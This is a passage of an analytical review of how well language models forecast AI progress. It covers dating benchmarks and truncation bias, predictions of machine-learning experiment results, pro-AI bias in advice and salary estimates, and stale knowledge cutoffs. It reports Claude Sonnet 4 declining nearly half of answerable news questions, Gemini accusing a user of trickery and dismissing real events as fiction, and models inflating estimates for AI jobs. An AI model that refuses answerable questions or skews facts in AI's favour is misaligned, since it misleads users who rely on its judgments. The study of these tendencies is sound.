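| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53.0% | 0.178 | 0.578 |

The constant date beat every model, but nobody could have known the average date until the collection was complete. The constant date's score also depends heavily on how much time the events cover. GPT-5.4's cutoff left only seven months of later events, so a date in the middle could be wrong by at most about three and a half months. If events were spread evenly, a middle date would score about 0.84 over those seven months and 0.55 over the 27 months of events after Llama 3.3's cutoff. Both figures are close to what the study reports, so the constant date's success is weak evidence of how well a real forecaster could have done.

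Llama 3.3 had the best date score, although it was the worst at choosing approaches. Many of its answers fell around mid-2025, well inside the period the study covers. Wu and colleagues point out that this kind of clustering can make a model's dates look more accurate than they are.

The date a model gives may also conflict with its other answers about the same event. One question was whether a model of limited size would reach set scores on tests of mathematics, programming and tool use by August 2025. DeepSeek R1 correctly predicted that this would happen, with 70% confidence. But when asked for a date, it answered July 2026. A user who saw only that date would conclude that the model predicted slower progress. This is a single example, but it suggests that it is useful to ask a tracker the same question in more than one way.

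### Search, and a comparison with people

Models might have dated advances badly only because they lacked background knowledge. To test this, Wu and colleagues ran some of the models on 500 events without search, with search limited to pages from before the model's cutoff, and with unlimited search. GPT-5.4's date score on events after its cutoff was 0.24 without search, 0.31 with limited search and 0.75 with unlimited search.

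Missing background therefore explains only a small part of the error. Even that part may be overstated, because searches limited by date can still return later information. When Paleka and colleagues restricted a search to pages from January to September 2024, it returned one that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. With unlimited search, GPT-5.4 could often look up the date, which no forecaster can do, so the jump to 0.75 doesn't show that it could have forecast much better.

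The comparison with people gives a better idea of what was possible. People and GPT-4o worked from the same packets of evidence on 100 AI events. People answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and 67.0% of the questions about approaches, compared with 40.0%. On dates, people scored 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.54.

However, GPT-4o is an old model whose knowledge ends in October 2023, while the people answered after many of the events had happened. They skipped any event they recognised, but they still knew roughly what AI had become able to do since 2023. They could also guess that many of the advances had already occurred and so rule out a lot of late dates. A newer model might have closed some of the gap. GPT-5.4 chose the right approach on 81.7% of all the study's AI questions, though people answered a different set.

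### Why a perfect forecaster would look late

The dates have a more basic problem, which better-written questions wouldn't fix. The dataset includes only advances that had occurred by March 2026, so it leaves out any advance that a model expected in 2025 and that still hasn't happened. Such cases would show that the model's prediction was too early.

Suppose that each of a large number of advances is equally likely to happen in any of the next 24 months. An unbiased forecaster who must name one date for each will say month 12. If researchers stop collecting at month 8, they will have only the earliest third of the advances, which happened in month 4 on average. The unbiased forecaster's dates will then seem eight months too late on average.

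More generally, if advances are spread evenly over *L* months and collection stops at month *c*, the honest forecast is *L*/2 and the collected advances average *c*/2. The apparent lateness is the difference:

(*L* − *c*)/2

Waiting until month 18 reduces the effect to three months, and it disappears only at month 24. The effect can also hide an error in the opposite direction. A forecaster who always said month 8 would be four months too early on average, but would look four months late if judged at month 8.

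Lehmann (2025) named and simulated this effect in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. The simulation had 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Whenever Lehmann examined the results before all the deadlines had passed, events had happened more often than the forecaster predicted. The effect also appeared in real forecasts from Metaculus. Of 2,018 settled questions, only 35 had deadlines still in the future, and all 35 had settled because the event had happened. Including them raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points.

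In CUSP the problem affects every date question, because none has a deadline and each exists only because its event happened. Statisticians call such data right-truncated. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, explain it with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 31 March could be in that group only if they died within five days, so the time from symptoms to death looks shorter in the group than it really was. Seaman and colleagues also show that researchers need outside information or assumptions to estimate how many cases take longer than the longest period observed. For the same reason, we can't determine from the CUSP dates alone how much of the lateness is real.

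The effect may also explain part of the difference between fields. In the formula, apparent lateness grows with *L*, so an honest forecaster would look later in a field where advances take longer to arrive. If AI advances tend to arrive sooner than biology advances, models would score better on AI even if they understood both fields equally well. Choosing popular AI papers could have the opposite effect, since papers become popular partly because their results are better than people expected.

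It would be a mistake to correct a tracker by subtracting the lateness that CUSP found. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, studied people whose forecasts receive a score as soon as the event occurs and who care less about scores that come later. They proved that the forecast with the best expected score is then

G(*t*) = F(*t*) · E[*d*(*T*) | *T* ≤ *t*] / E[*d*(*T*)]

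Here F(*t*) is the true probability that the event happens by time *t*, *T* is when it happens, and *d*(*T*) is how much a score at that time counts. Since later scores count for less, G is never below F, and the forecaster does best by naming dates that are too early. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence that forecasters in a real tournament shifted their forecasts in response to this incentive.

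A dataset with a closing date is an extreme case, in which events up to month *c* count fully and later ones are excluded. The formula then becomes F(*t*)/F(*c*) for any time *t* up to *c*. In the 24-month example, this moves the median of the forecast from month 12 to month 4. Training a tracker on such data would therefore reward answers that are eight months too early when judged against all the advances.

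### What survives

Comparisons between models on the same events are more reliable, because the closing date is the same for both. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have cutoffs only two months apart, yet their median errors differ by 22 months. The closing date can't explain a difference that large, so at least one model must have dated advances badly. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4o was much too late or Llama 3.3 was too early.

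Questions set before the outcome are a better test of whether models predict advances too late. The study has a small set of these, called the Time Capsule, and Wu and colleagues report the outcome of just one. They asked the models when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI can operate a computer, would reach 83%. The best score in April 2026 was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than all six models had predicted.

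This result fits the tendency of human forecasters to expect too little of AI. The models didn't need to know the current record, because the question supplied it. But the advance came within about a month, which left almost no room for an answer that was too early. The question also has a known outcome only because the advance came quickly. Had the record stood at 81% for a year, the models might have turned out to be too optimistic, but the question could not have been scored in May. Writing the question first is therefore not enough. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could already be checked at the time of scoring.

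Other Time Capsule questions meet that standard once their dates arrive, because they concern a score on a fixed date, and researchers can score a forecast whether it turns out too high or too low. The models predicted that the best score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, would be between 59% and 68% in October 2026, up from 56.8% in April. Some of the later forecasts are inconsistent. DeepSeek R1 predicted that the record would be 64% in April 2027 and 62% six months later, although a record can't fall.

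A tracker could also give a probability for each month instead of a single date, as Lehmann prefers. In the example with 24 months, an honest forecaster would expect a third of the advances by month 8, and anyone could then count how many had happened. That requires a list of possible advances drawn up beforehand, including those that never happen. CUSP started from published papers and has no such list.

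The study gives only weak evidence that language models predict that AI advances will come later than they do. This bias may well be real, but its size is unknown. One possible cause is outdated beliefs about what AI can already do.

All six models now have newer successors, and nobody seems to have published results for those on the same questions. The nearest recent evidence is from a different task. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports that language models correctly picked which of two named AI systems would do better on a test 77 to 80% of the time. They were less accurate for systems released after their own cutoff, but still more accurate than always picking the newer system. A simple statistical method that used only features of the systems' names lost about as much accuracy, which suggests that newer systems are harder to rank in any case. Knowing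 how strong a named system is could help a tracker forecast, but this result doesn't show whether newer models are better at dating advances.

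## Predicting the results of machine-learning experiments

The CUSP dataset includes only advances that happened. Machine-learning experiments allow a fairer test because researchers can run every idea on a list and count the failures as well as the successes. The best models can usually predict whether a change to a program will help, but they are less reliable at predicting how much it will help.

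### Forecasting the effect of 269 ideas

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) is based on eight past competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. The tasks included recognising dog breeds, flagging toxic comments and predicting taxi fares. For each task, the researchers chose a working program that scored near the middle of the leaderboard. A language model proposed four changes to it, then two further changes to each of the four new programs, and wrote the code for all 12. Three models each did this for every task, producing 288 ideas. The analysis covers 269 of them because some runs failed and some predictions were unusable.

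To get bad outcomes as well as good ones, the researchers asked the models for some ideas that would improve the score and an equal number that would worsen it but still look like something a competent researcher might try. Both kinds of idea often failed to have the intended effect. Of the ideas meant to improve the score, 88% of Fable 5.1's did so, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's.

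For each change, five models then saw the task, the existing code and its score, the idea and the new code, and predicted the new score. They were predicting the effect of an implemented idea, not their own chance of completing a task. Since each task has its own scale, the researchers measured changes in units of σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task.

For each model, they fitted a straight line to the predicted changes as a function of the actual changes. R² measures how closely the points follow the line, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect fit. The slope is the average increase in the predicted change for each one-unit increase in the actual change.

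| Model | R² | Slope | Direction predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

Only about 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always predicting a worse score would have been right roughly 57% of the time. This makes the models' accuracy at predicting direction a little less impressive, but all five beat that baseline. They did better when very small changes, whose direction may be due to luck, were excluded.

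Prediction accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. In one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the penalty on large values in the initial classifier ten times stronger, as a change that should lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a fall, of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ.

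More reasoning helped only the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. R² hardly changed for the other two models.

Bansal and colleagues found no sign of self-preference. They checked whether a model was more optimistic about its own ideas than other models were, after adjusting for each model's general optimism. The average difference was 0.01σ (95% interval −0.06σ to +0.08σ). This is reassuring about forecasts, but may not apply to ratings of finished work, such as those behind Anthropic's index of AI-led research.

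### Do the models underestimate large changes?

Every slope in the table is below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. For example, when a change improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2σ on average. Their conclusion is accurate, but it doesn't show that the predictions were too small, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a slope below 1 unless its forecasts were always exactly right.

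To see why, let *x* be the predicted change and *y* the actual one. The slope of the fitted line is

*b* = Cov(*x*, *y*) / Var(*y*)

and the fit is

R² = Cov(*x*, *y*)² / (Var(*x*) · Var(*y*))

where Var is the variance and Cov the covariance. For forecasts of a quantity, calibration means that whenever the forecast is *x*, the outcomes average *x*. The forecaster's errors then average zero at every value of *x*, so they are uncorrelated with *x*, and Cov(*x*, *y*) = Var(*x*). Putting this into both formulas gives

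*b* = Var(*x*) / Var(*y*) = R²

A calibrated forecaster with Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 would therefore have a slope of 0.49. Opus 5.5's slope is 0.61, so its predictions are more spread out than its accuracy justifies. The other four models' predictions are also too spread out.

Fitting the line the other way round, with the actual change (*y*) as a function of the prediction (*x*), shows how much the models exaggerate. That slope is Cov(*x*, *y*)/Var(*x*), which equals R²/*b*. It is 1 for a calibrated forecaster and below 1 for one whose predictions tend to overstate changes. It is about 0.80 for Opus 5.5, 0.72 for Fable 5.1, 0.68 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.72 for GLM-5.3 and 0.62 for Kimi K3. When Opus 5.5's prediction was 1σ above its average prediction, the actual change was only about 0.8σ above the average change.

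A small example shows how the same forecasts can look both exaggerated and too cautious. Suppose an idea's effect is the sum of its quality, which is +1 or −1, and luck, which is also +1 or −1. The four equally likely outcomes are +2, 0, 0 and −2. A forecaster who can see quality but not luck should predict +1 for every good idea, since good ideas end at +2 or 0. If the forecaster predicts +1.25 instead, the forecast is too high for good ideas on average. Yet every idea that ends at +2 had a forecast of only +1.25, so anyone who starts from those successes will conclude that the forecaster was too cautious. In this example, R² is 0.50, the slope is 0.625 and the reverse slope is 0.80, which nearly match Opus 5.5's values.

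The largest outcomes are partly the result of luck, which nobody can forecast. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated the consequences in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, comparing an ideal forecast with a deliberately bad one that always added 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the bad forecast's average error was about four times as large. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, its average error was smaller, at 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the ideal forecast.

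*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome, and gives supermarket sales as an example. When cases are grouped by outcome, any item that sold nothing on a given day will look over-forecast, because expected sales are always above zero. A shop manager therefore can't use that result to judge whether to trust the forecasts.

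Someone using a tracker, like the manager, has a forecast but no outcome yet, so the reverse slope is the one that matters, and they should shrink Opus 5.5's predicted changes by about a fifth. The original slope measures how much warning the forecasts gave of the changes that turned out to be large. It implies that many of the biggest improvements will follow fairly modest forecasts, so a user who waits for a dramatic forecast will miss some of them.

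The evidence for overstatement is reasonably strong. If the 269 ideas were independent, the 95% interval for the reverse slope would be about 0.70 to 0.90 for Opus 5.5 and 0.43 to 0.81 for Kimi K3. The true intervals are probably wider, because many ideas build on the same program. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so the measured changes include some random variation, which lowers the original slope and makes the models look more cautious than they are. This variation doesn't bias the reverse slope.

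The overstatement accounts for little of the models' error, most of which comes from misjudging particular ideas. If the average prediction matches the average outcome, rescaling the predictions would reduce the mean squared error by only about 5% for either model. The models exaggerated harmful changes as well as helpful ones, so the overstatement is not optimism about AI.

It also removes an apparent conflict with *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which found that GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the results of 70 survey experiments but overestimated effect sizes. Bansal and colleagues present their own finding as the opposite bias, but judged from the predictions, their models overestimated effects too.

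### Choosing well is not the same as forecasting well

Models can be good at choosing experiments without being good at forecasting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently models choose experiments. Each model had 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip for training AI, to get the best score it could on a research task. It designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, so the comparison depended more on judgment than on programming skill. Twenty-four experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, worked with the same coding model and limits. Each model's score was compared with the best expert attempt on the same task.

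Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means, roughly, that it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Fable 5.1 was 1.7 times as efficient and GPT-6 Astra 1.6 times, but both of their intervals include 1. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Measured from a naive starting point, Opus 5.5's final scores were 1.14 times the experts', not 2.3 times, and the ratio of scores has doubled only about every 15 months. The two measures probably differ because of diminishing returns. When the last few improvements take many hours, a slightly better researcher saves a lot of time.

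Jaffe and Sherburn tested forecasting separately, on 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. Models read the description of an experiment, along with earlier experiments from the same run and their scores, and predicted the new score. The researchers measured error relative to the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Predicting the previous score again gave an error of 0.61, and the lowest possible error is about 0.21 because identical runs vary randomly. Models have closed around half of that gap, but their error is falling by only about 0.05 a year. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap in about October 2030. The study gives no expert scores for this test, so people may be no better at it.

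A model can be good at choosing the best idea but bad at forecasting how much each idea will help, or the reverse, because choosing requires only the right order. Suppose three ideas would raise a score by one, two and three points. A model that predicts gains of 10, 20 and 30 points will choose the best idea, although its forecasts are ten times too high. If it instead predicts two points for all three, its forecasts will be off by at most one point, but it will have no basis for choosing.

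A language model can predict experimental results more accurately than a simple statistical method and still be worse at choosing which ideas to try. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, had Claude Opus 5 predict the effects of changes meant to make a language model produce text faster. With records of past experiments, its average error was 1.3 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 13.2 for a simple statistical method based on the most similar past experiments. But when each could pick three ideas out of 16, the simple method's best pick fell short of the best available idea by an average of 1.6 tokens per second, and Opus 5's by 2.5.

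In early trials for *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) found language models unreliable at forecasting scores, so they asked for comparisons instead. An AI research agent generated 15 possible changes at a time, and a language model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, to decide which one to run. With this help, the agent took about 15 hours to match what it otherwise achieved in 24.

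Someone who chooses experiments can also learn from each result and abandon a bad idea, whereas a tracker usually has to predict a number for an experiment that someone else designed. A tracker may also have to judge whether a reported improvement is real. In TasteVal, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, so its high efficiency is weak evidence that it would recognise a lucky result in someone else's paper.

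### From small tasks to the frontier

Bansal and colleagues used no tasks that involved training a language model, and each run had to finish within 15 minutes. TasteVal's tasks are closer to the work of AI companies, but they still use one chip and provide a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. If frontier progress depends on new ideas, these tests provide little evidence about whether models could foresee it.

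The experiments by Wang and colleagues are the most relevant, because they tested changes to how language models are trained or run. The 2,653 experiments involved models with up to seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Across five settings, the rank correlation between Opus 5's predictions and the actual gains averaged 0.51 without records of earlier experiments and 0.77 with them. In one setting, records raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.89, while increasing the reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest raised it only to 0.65. This puts trackers outside the AI companies at a disadvantage, because they can't see most of the companies' experiments.

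A tracker that correctly predicts that a change will help a small model may still be wrong about its effect on a large one, because results from small experiments often don't hold at larger scales. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes how researchers have long tried to predict the results of large training runs from small ones, and cites a survey that found estimates based on small models unreliable.

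Even a sound measurement on small tasks can shift a forecast substantially. Jaffe and Sherburn put the rate of improvement they measured into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI might speed up its own development, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call such results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", because the calculation assumes that judgment improves as fast in frontier research as it does on their one-chip tasks. It also assumes that skills they didn't measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve equally fast.

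Forecasting frontier progress also means predicting the combined effect of many changes. This total is easier to predict than the effect of any one idea because independent errors partly cancel out, but a shared tendency to exaggerate does not. If the effects simply added up and every forecast gain were too large by the same proportion as Opus 5.5's, the total would be about 25% too high. A forecaster would also need to know which ideas companies will try, how much computing power they will have and when they will release the results, and none of these experiments tests that.

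## Favouring AI and lagging behind it: two opposite effects of training data

The machine-learning experiments gave each model the code and the current score, so its general beliefs about AI mattered little. An ordinary tracker relies on such beliefs much more, and its training text can distort them in either direction. Text that promotes AI may make a tracker too favourable towards it (hype absorption). Training text also predates the tracker's use, so some of the tracker's beliefs may be stale. Because AI mostly improves, stale beliefs usually make a tracker underrate it.

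### AI in open-ended advice

The main evidence that models favour AI comes from *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* by Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026). They released a first version in January 2026 and later revised it with 11 newer models, four closed (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3) and seven open. The results below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

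In the first experiment, each model answered 100 questions with a ranked list of five recommendations. The questions covered investments, study, careers and startups, and none mentioned AI. AI appeared in 75% of the 1,100 lists, and its average position when it appeared was 1.23, so models usually put it first. It appeared in 99% of lists for study and for startups, 61% for careers and 41% for investments.

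This is weak evidence of bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear in a good list. The percentages also depend on which questions were chosen. Two-fifths of the startup questions were about software ideas, where AI is an obvious answer, while two-fifths of the investment questions were about asset classes or portfolio strategies, where AI hardly fits. Every question asked for the best or most promising options at present, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite other work which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

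An experiment that appears only in the January version suggests that AI may be prominent in these models without being rated highly. Across 12 open models, it compared the internal representations of 14 academic fields with those of short phrases. "Artificial Intelligence" was on average the closest field both to phrases such as "The leading academic discipline" and to phrases such as "The most disappointing academic discipline".

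### Salaries and degree counts

The other two experiments are more informative because they compare models' estimates with official records. For salaries, Trabelsi and colleagues used applications for H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreign workers. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 non-AI jobs of the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. They gave the models the job title, occupation, city, industry and number of positions, but not the employer or the pay.

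On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, a difference of 7.5 percentage points (95% interval 6.2 to 8.8). The difference was positive for every model, from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One of the 11 models, Qwen3.6-27B, also classified the job titles as AI or non-AI. A human expert agreed with it on 190 of 200 titles, and leaving out its salary estimates hardly changed the average difference (7.7 points).

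A follow-up tested the effect of the title alone, using 495 pairs of one AI job and one non-AI job and combining each title with each set of job details. The AI title raised the models' pay estimate by 10.2% (9.0 to 11.4), nearly four times the recorded pay difference of about 2.7% between the jobs in these pairs. However, Trabelsi and colleagues replaced the whole title, so some of the effect may come from other differences between the titles, such as one suggesting a more senior post.

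It is also unclear which salary figure the estimates were compared with. The study's appendix describes the recorded salary as the "prevailing wage", which in a visa application means the going rate for an occupation, area and skill level. Employers may pay more than this. If AI employers usually pay more, a model that estimated their actual pay correctly would seem to overestimate it. However, the researchers selected records by the salary offered, so they may have used that figure and described it loosely. This uncertainty affects the comparison with 2.7%, but not the 10.2% effect of the title.

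The third experiment asked how many degrees or other awards a programme at an American institution had conferred in a given year. Its 608 records from 2022 to 2024 were half from AI programmes and half from neighbouring subjects such as computer science and information technology. The matching took account of the year, the level of the award, the institution's type, size and region, and the previous year's count, which the models also saw. Since some programmes conferred nothing, the study measured error with the ratio

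(1 + predicted count) / (1 + actual count)

After adjustment, this ratio was 28.5% higher for AI programmes (12.8 to 46.3). This doesn't mean the models predicted 28.5% too many graduates, because very small errors in very small programmes have a large influence on the result. Predicting one award where there were none gives a ratio of 2, while predicting 101 where there were 100 gives about 1.01. The actual count was zero in 209 of the 608 records.

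A favourable tendency is fairly likely, but 28.5% is only a rough estimate of its size. The effect was 38.9% when the comparison was with computer science alone, but 14.6% (0.3 to 30.9) among programmes with a record from the previous year, which suggests that the newness of many AI programmes explains part of it. When each year was analysed separately, only 2024 showed a clear effect. The estimates for all 11 models were in AI's favour, ranging from 7% for Qwen3.6-27B to 92% for Claude Sonnet 5, but the interval excluded zero for only six.

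### Hype, real growth or commercial training?

AI has grown and AI jobs pay well, which could explain much of the advice. These facts don't easily explain the other results, because the study compared estimates with records for both AI and similar alternatives. Outdated information about a growing field should also have made the estimates too low, but they were too high.

Commercial interest is harder to rule out. Companies that sell AI train these models, and may train them to speak well of it, even unintentionally. The January version seemed to support this. Its closed models included AI in 88% of their lists, compared with 75% for open models, and their extra overestimate of AI salaries was 10.3 points, compared with 4.2. With the newer models in the revision, the first gap nearly closed, at about 78% for closed models and 74% for open ones, and the second reversed, at 7.0 points for closed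 models and 7.8 for open ones. Trabelsi and colleagues changed the salary method as well as the models, so it's unclear why the gaps changed.

Comparing open with closed models doesn't isolate the effect of commercial motives, because the open ones also come from companies with a stake in AI, including Google, IBM and Meta. A better test would compare the same model before and after its developer trained it to be an assistant. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that training text linking AI with growth, instructions that tell a model it is an AI, and training that rewards agreeable answers may all contribute, but they didn't test these explanations.

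Not all text about AI is favourable. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) reviews research on public attitudes and concludes that they are "neither uniformly positive nor negative". In the studies it describes, people associated AI writing with lower quality and disliked AI art on TikTok, but students generally felt positive about ChatGPT. A model trained on such text could learn either attitude, depending on the subject.

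More importantly, a model can favour AI as a career without overstating what AI can do. Salaries depend on the supply of engineers and the demand for them, and someone who expects AI to take over much of an AI engineer's work might even predict that those salaries will fall. Likewise, a person can think AI shares are a poor investment because investors have already priced in rapid progress. The salary experiment does show that an AI label can raise a model's numerical estimate when everything else stays the same. A tracker might react in the same way to a claim about a new system, and summaries that drop the caveats from promotional pages could add to the effect. But nobody seems to have measured how much hype models absorb into their forecasts of AI capabilities.

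### How far behind old text leaves a tracker

The size of the opposite error depends on how fast AI improves. If a measure of ability doubles every *d* months, a figure that is *a* months old equals today's value multiplied by

2^(−*a*/*d*)

METR found a doubling time of four months, so a figure from 12 months ago is three doublings behind and too low by a factor of 8. The 12 months include the time since the model's knowledge cutoff, so text that was typically six months old at the cutoff is typically a year old when someone uses the model six months later.

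The factor of 8 applies if the tracker repeats the typical figure. If it instead averaged sources spread evenly over the past 24 months, its estimate would be too low by a factor of about 4.2, because the newest figures are also the largest. It could do better still by extending the trend from a figure's date. But if it used the older pace of a doubling every seven months, it would multiply the year-old figure by only 3.3, and its estimate would still be too low by a factor of 2.4.

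### Uneven knowledge before the cutoff

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues found in *LLMLagBench* (2025) that a model's knowledge often fades well before its cutoff. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. They checked these by hand, rejected those that a model could answer without having read the news, and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. DeepSeek-V3 also scored each answer from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two people. The researchers then used a statistical method to look for dates at which a model's average score dropped abruptly.

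| Model | Declared cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Drops detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

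Of the 35 models, 22 had more than one drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. In the middle period it declined to answer nearly half the questions, even though that period falls before its declared cutoff. Some of this may reflect a learned tendency to decline questions about recent events, which lowers the score as much as missing knowledge does.

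Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such early drops may reflect separate phases of training. But 11 models from nine developers have a drop dated either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training phase at the same point, so this can't be the whole explanation. The questions may become harder after that date, or the web text shared by developers may cover later events less thoroughly. Grok-4 answered well until late 2024, so the later questions were at least answerable.

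Many models knew less about the last year or two before their training cutoff than about earlier years, and those recent years matter most for judging AI. But the questions covered general news, and the models tested are now at least a year old, so current models may know recent AI research better or worse than these results suggest.

The answers about cutoffs are more relevant here because they are models' statements about themselves. Developers had declared a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. When asked, 17 of these models gave an earlier date, six gave the same date and none gave a later one. Grok-4's answer was about a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B's was almost three years too early. A likely reason is that training text mostly describes older models, which have older cutoffs. This is a small example of models underrating AI, in this case themselves.

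### Models that treat the present as fiction

A tracker with search can find recent results but may still treat them as false. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 without an internet connection. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model rejected the date and accused Karpathy of trickery, then apologised once it was online. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a request to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. In its reasoning, the model classed the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" because of the date.

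Search didn't always prevent this. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes a February 2026 test in which Gemini 3.0 Pro was asked which language models were at the frontier. The search results mentioned GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, which both existed, but the model called them "speculative" in its reasoning and treated them as part of a hypothetical future. The same source reports that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. These are anecdotes about one model family, but they show how a tracker could retrieve the right page and still discount it.

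Stating the date in the instructions may be only a partial remedy. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to measure which year a model treats as current. The first asked the model for the year. The second gave it the words "In [year] there" and checked whether it continued with a past verb, such as "was", or a present or future one, such as "is" or "will". The model's implicit present is the year at which the balance shifts from past verbs to present or future ones.

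Among 13 models without assistant training, the implicit present was on average 10 months away from the end of the training data. It was too early in eight, too late in one and exact to the year in four. Instructions that named a different year changed the stated year 94.6% of the time but the implicit present only 1.7% of the time. A tracker may therefore report today's date correctly while treating some recent years as the future. These were mostly small models and the test was about grammar, so it's unclear how much this affects judgments about AI. Hossain and colleagues found that putting a date in front of a question did help small models recall newer office-holders.

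Old text is only part of the cause, at least in Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes a test in which Gemini summarised documents dated 2026, using 800 prompts, while another model checked for signs that it doubted the date. The researchers then took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet undergone supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and trained it on 10,000 prompts with such answers. The doubt persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but largely disappeared when other companies' models had answered the same prompts.

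About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts removed the doubt about the date, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. So a new model can inherit outdated habits from the older model that wrote its examples, and removing the obvious cases may not help. It could inherit a low opinion of what AI can do in the same way, though the experiment didn't test that. A commenter on the post found similar doubts about the date in Google's open Gemma models, but not many more than in Alibaba's Qwen, so the problem may not be specific to Google.

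### Telling the two effects apart

If a tracker has absorbed hype, it should be too favourable even about AI systems it knows well, and more favourable about AI than about comparable technologies. If its beliefs are stale, its judgment of older systems should barely suffer, but it should increasingly underrate new ones as its information ages. Stale beliefs should also affect its judgment of other fields that change quickly. Current figures should largely correct stale beliefs, if the tracker accepts them, but should not reduce the effect of hype. The late dates in the CUSP study fit stale beliefs better than hype, though they are weak evidence for either.

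The two errors can also cancel. If a tracker exaggerates AI's abilities by a factor *H* and relies on figures *a* months old, then approximately

log₂(estimate / true value) = log₂ *H* − *a*/*d*

Suppose a tracker exaggerated AI ability by 10%, about as much as an AI title raised the salary estimates. If ability doubled every four months, relying on figures 17 days old would cancel the exaggeration, and older figures would make the tracker's estimates too low. Even if the tracker doubled its figures, its estimates would be too low once those figures were more than four months old. For measures that grow this fast, lag is therefore likely to be the larger error unless the tracker has current information. For measures that change slowly, such as how reliable a product is in daily use, exaggeration could easily be the larger error.

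The equation also suggests an experiment. Researchers could choose a set of AI measures in advance, give a tracker figures of different ages, and plot its error against the age of the figures. The downward slope would show the lag, and any overestimate with fresh figures would show exaggeration. Each question would need to require some judgment, such as predicting the same system's score on another test, because the tracker could otherwise just repeat a figure it had read. Adding measures from other fast-moving fields would show whether the tracker exaggerates those too or only AI.

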